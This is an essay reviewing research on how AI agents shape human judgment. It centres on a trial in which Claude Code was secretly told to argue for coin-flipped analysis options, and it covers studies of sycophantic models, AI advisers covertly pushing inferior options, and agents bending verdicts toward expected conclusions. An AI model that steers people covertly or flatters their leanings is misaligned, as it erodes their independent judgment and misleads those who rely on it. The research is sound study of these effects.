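Carro and colleagues used only questions with known answers. They left out subjective questions because a change of mind on those wouldn't necessarily have been an improvement.

Even some of the known answers are open to argument. The researchers wrote the statements themselves from published sources and did not have experts check them. For example, they count it as true that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, but a well-informed reader could reject this by taking "organ" to mean a working heart or kidney.

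An earlier study with the same lead author did use subjective questions, with models as judges. Its main finding is its title, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025). This could be useful on factual questions, because a capable model's belief is usually right. But on a moral question, a judge who follows the more persuasive debater may just adopt the model's opinion.

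Confidence-weighted voting could also mislead. In a dispute about blame, the most confident judge may be confident only because they once had a similar quarrel, and weighting votes by confidence would give that judge the most influence.

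## Experts making judgment calls with an AI agent

When several answers are defensible, researchers can't score a person's judgment, but they can measure how far an AI agent influences it. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) measured this influence in 50 practitioners of causal inference, who use data to work out what caused what. The researchers secretly used coin flips to decide which options each person's agent would favor. On four choices of method, the practitioners chose the option their agent favored 86% of the time. People usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026).

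### Five decisions without a right answer

The analysts estimated how much an advisory program had helped the farms of a fictional cooperative, then recommended expanding or ending it. The board wanted to see a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%. They worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and had five decisions to make, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

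| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare their productivity, adjusting for other differences | Compare how much their productivity changed over time |
| Which farms the result describes | All members | Only farms enrolled in the program |
| How to weight the farms | By production | Equally |
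| What to recommend | Expand the program | End it |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. Weighting by production makes sense if the cooperative cares about its total harvest, and equal weighting if it cares about the typical member.

Hidden instructions told the agent which option to argue for. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, the instructions also told it to stay honest, leave the data alone and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted its position.

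Without the coin flips, an analyst who agreed with the agent might simply have recognized the same good method. The flips create two groups that differ, apart from chance, only in what the agent favored. For options A and B, the agent's influence is

$$P(\text{analyst chooses A} \mid \text{agent favors A}) - P(\text{analyst chooses A} \mid \text{agent favors B}).$$

Suppose 90% of experts choose yield per hectare when the agent favors it, and 18% choose it when the agent favors the alternative. The agent's influence is then 72 percentage points, regardless of which measure is better. In the first group 90% followed the agent, and in the second 82% did, an average of 86%. The 72-point influence and the 86% average match the trial's overall results.

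If nobody picked an option just to defy the agent, the 72 points mean that the coin flip determined 72% of the choices. The other 28% would have been the same whichever way the coin landed, and half of those matched the agent's position by chance.

### Where the agent's influence showed

Herdağdelen and colleagues registered four effects that they planned to measure, although 17 analysts had already started by then:

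| What the agent's position changed | Effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Which option analysts chose on the four questions of method | 72 points | below 0.001 |
| Whether they abandoned a side they had already taken | 53 points | below 0.001 |
| What they recommended | 17 points | 0.069 |
| Whether they recommended against their own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |

The last two effects were not statistically significant. Each analyst made only one recommendation, and with 50 analysts a 17-point difference comes to about four people in a group of 25. The trial could easily miss a real effect of that size.

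The agent may also have influenced the recommendations through the choice of methods. The four positions on method correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Choices of method change the estimate, which determines whether the program reaches the board's threshold. An analyst could therefore resist the agent's view on expanding the program and still reach a conclusion that earlier coin flips had largely decided. This analysis was exploratory, with only about three people for each of the 16 combinations of positions (50 people in total).

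Experience didn't reliably protect the analysts. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI made no reliable difference either. This seems to conflict with *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), in which 20 professionals took a data-science hiring test with an agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions, and experts more often slowed down to examine the agent's work. But the tasks differ, because expertise helps people find mistakes, and neither option was a mistake on any of the cooperative's four questions of method.

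### Whether the analysts were wrong to follow

Following a sound argument isn't an error. The agent had honest reasons for every option, and an analyst with no opinion lost nothing obvious by accepting them. The agent stated its position first on 77% of the decisions, probably often before the analyst had formed a view. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. The instructions also made the agent more partisan than an ordinary assistant might be.

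Working with the agent also had benefits. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The coin flips determined what the agent favored, not who had an agent, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, removing the agent could easily do more harm than its influence does.

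An employer who sees an expert's name on a report will take it as evidence that the expert weighed the alternatives, but on 39% of the decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about other options. Among those who had taken a side, 60% switched when the agent disagreed. Given the 53-point effect, that implies that only about 7% switched when it agreed. Some may have had good reasons to switch, but a coin flip determined which reasons they heard.

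The analysts' own accounts rarely showed this. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. That 15% is weaker evidence that analysts hid the agent's influence or were unaware of it than it looks, because people asked why they chose a method normally give the reason and not its source. They also remembered most of their decisions accurately. But 52% considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's, and those who always followed the agent were as confident as everyone else.

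People behaved similarly before AI agents existed. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers showed real estate agents and students listings with altered prices. The prices swayed both groups equally, but the students admitted it and the professionals largely denied it.

### Disputes that agents have already framed

The analysts had one adviser, whereas a person who settles a debate hears from both sides. On questions with known answers, people judged better after a debate than after hearing one adviser. An opponent would at least have told the analysts that another defensible option existed.

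But two debaters argue only about where they disagree. Suppose one agent wants to expand the farm program and the other wants to end it, and both have measured yield per hectare across all members. A person choosing between them would never consider yield per unit of cost, even though it might reverse the result. Shared assumptions like this are likely when the debaters are copies of one model. When the researchers ran their agent without assigning it any positions, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many teams rely on the same model, their separate reports could also agree only because they share its assumptions.

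Agents' conclusions can also differ more than their analyses do. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), Claude Code analyzed whether immigration reduces support for social policies. When instructed to select results that fit this hypothesis, it changed its verdicts but not its estimates. Someone reconciling two such reports should compare the estimates first, since they may not differ.

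Before choosing a side, the person judging the debate needs a list of the choices the agents made differently and a list of the choices they all made the same way. An ordinary debate transcript provides only the list of differences.

### Recording one's own view first

Writing down an opinion before reading the agents' arguments is a simple precaution, but it doesn't stop people from being swayed. The 60% who switched had already taken a side. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people rated four options, consulted an AI adviser and rated them again. Some advisers were secretly promoting an inferior option. They shifted preferences toward it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones, and more than three-quarters of the people they advised called them helpful. Since everyone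 gave a first rating, the experiment can't show whether people would have moved further without one.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,500 people which way they leaned on tasks that included moral and other subjective choices. Some then decided alone, while others first chatted with a model, starting with a message that gave their leaning. The model offered 63% more arguments for that leaning than against it. People who leaned in opposite directions still ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after chatting than those who decided alone. The effect was about the same for subjective and objective tasks. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed by Conlon and Schwardmann had expected the chats to drive people apart.

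Here too everyone stated a leaning first, so the study didn't test whether writing one down helps. It does suggest keeping the note where the agents can't read it, because a model given the person's view will choose its arguments to suit. The note is mainly useful after the decision. If the decision differs from the note, the person can ask which fact or argument changed their mind, and a colleague can check whether it justifies the change.

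Stronger evidence supports requiring people to give reasons when they decide. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested this with students, who each received eight AI suggestions for improving a research proposal. Four were deliberately flawed: one cited invented references, for example, and another recommended irrelevant data. The main comparison included 129 students. Those who only had to accept or reject each suggestion adopted 65% of the flawed ones. Those who also had to justify each decision in writing adopted 41%, and they accepted sound suggestions at least as often (86% compared with 81%).

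Many of these justifications were superficial, and the method worked on suggestions that contained something to find. On a judgment call, a person can meet the requirement by copying the agent's argument, as many of the analysts did after the fact. It would be better to require the person to explain why a competent colleague might choose the other option.

### Seeing the strongest case for each option

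The trial's researchers attribute the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option." They suggest that agents present the best argument for every option, or ask for the person's view before giving their own. This would make it harder to overlook an alternative, but the person might still favor whichever case comes first or reads better. In the chats that Conlon and Schwardmann studied, people with opposite leanings moved closer together when the model gave a larger share of opposing arguments. This offers some indirect support, but it is a correlation, and people can move closer together without deciding well.

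An organization could test the method on its own staff. It would give the same two cases to several reviewers and flip a coin for each reviewer to decide which case they read first, as in the order check for model judges, or which case the agent endorses. If 70% choose option A when it comes first and 40% choose it when it comes second, reading order shifts the choice by 30 percentage points.

### Deciding in advance what goes to a person

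Letting people decide case by case whether a question needs more thought is risky. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice are less willing to withhold judgment, even when the advice is wrong and they earn money for accuracy. In one experiment, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and declining to answer cost nothing. A person who feels unsure about a dispute may therefore settle it anyway once an agent has supplied an answer.

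One rule is to call a person whenever the agents disagree. Under this rule, the agents should answer before any discussion, since discussion removes most disagreement whether or not it corrects errors. The rule misses any choice that all the agents make the same way by default, so a designer also needs a list of decisions that always go to a person. For the farm program, the list might include what counts as productivity and whose farms matter, because both depend on what the cooperative wants.

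Such a list could send far too many questions to people. One way to shorten it is to have an agent run the analysis under each option and refer only the choices that change the recommendation. Suppose the estimated gains are these (the numbers are invented):

| | All members | Enrolled farms only |
|---|---|---|
| Yield per hectare | 5% | 7% |
| Yield per unit of cost | 1% | 6% |

With a threshold of 4%, the board first has to choose a measure. If it chooses yield per hectare, the program passes for either group of farms, and nobody needs to settle which group matters. If it chooses yield per unit of cost, the outcome depends on the group, so the board should choose that too. Four two-way choices produce only 16 versions of an analysis, which an agent can run quickly. But the method can't reveal an option nobody listed, and it doesn't work for a summary, where the possible choices are open-ended.

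Settling judgment calls beforehand can also make agents' conclusions depend less on what they expect to find. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), agents analyzed the same medical evidence under different descriptions. They always reached the expected conclusion when the exposure was described as alcohol, but did so 88 percentage points less often when the description made that conclusion seem unlikely. The gap fell to 72 points when the instructions specified which effect to estimate, and to 54 when they also identified the measurements taken after the exposure, so more than half of it remained.

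There is weaker evidence about which disputes people should decide themselves. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (2026) draws on interviews with 17 scientists about what they want to verify and keep under human control. Interviews can show which decisions people would be uncomfortable delegating, but not whether people would make those decisions better. Referrals also take time, and a reviewer with two minutes for each case will probably approve whatever the agents have proposed. The organization will then have a person's approval without that person's independent judgment. For disputes about values, the organization could instead report the disagreement and name the person who has to decide.
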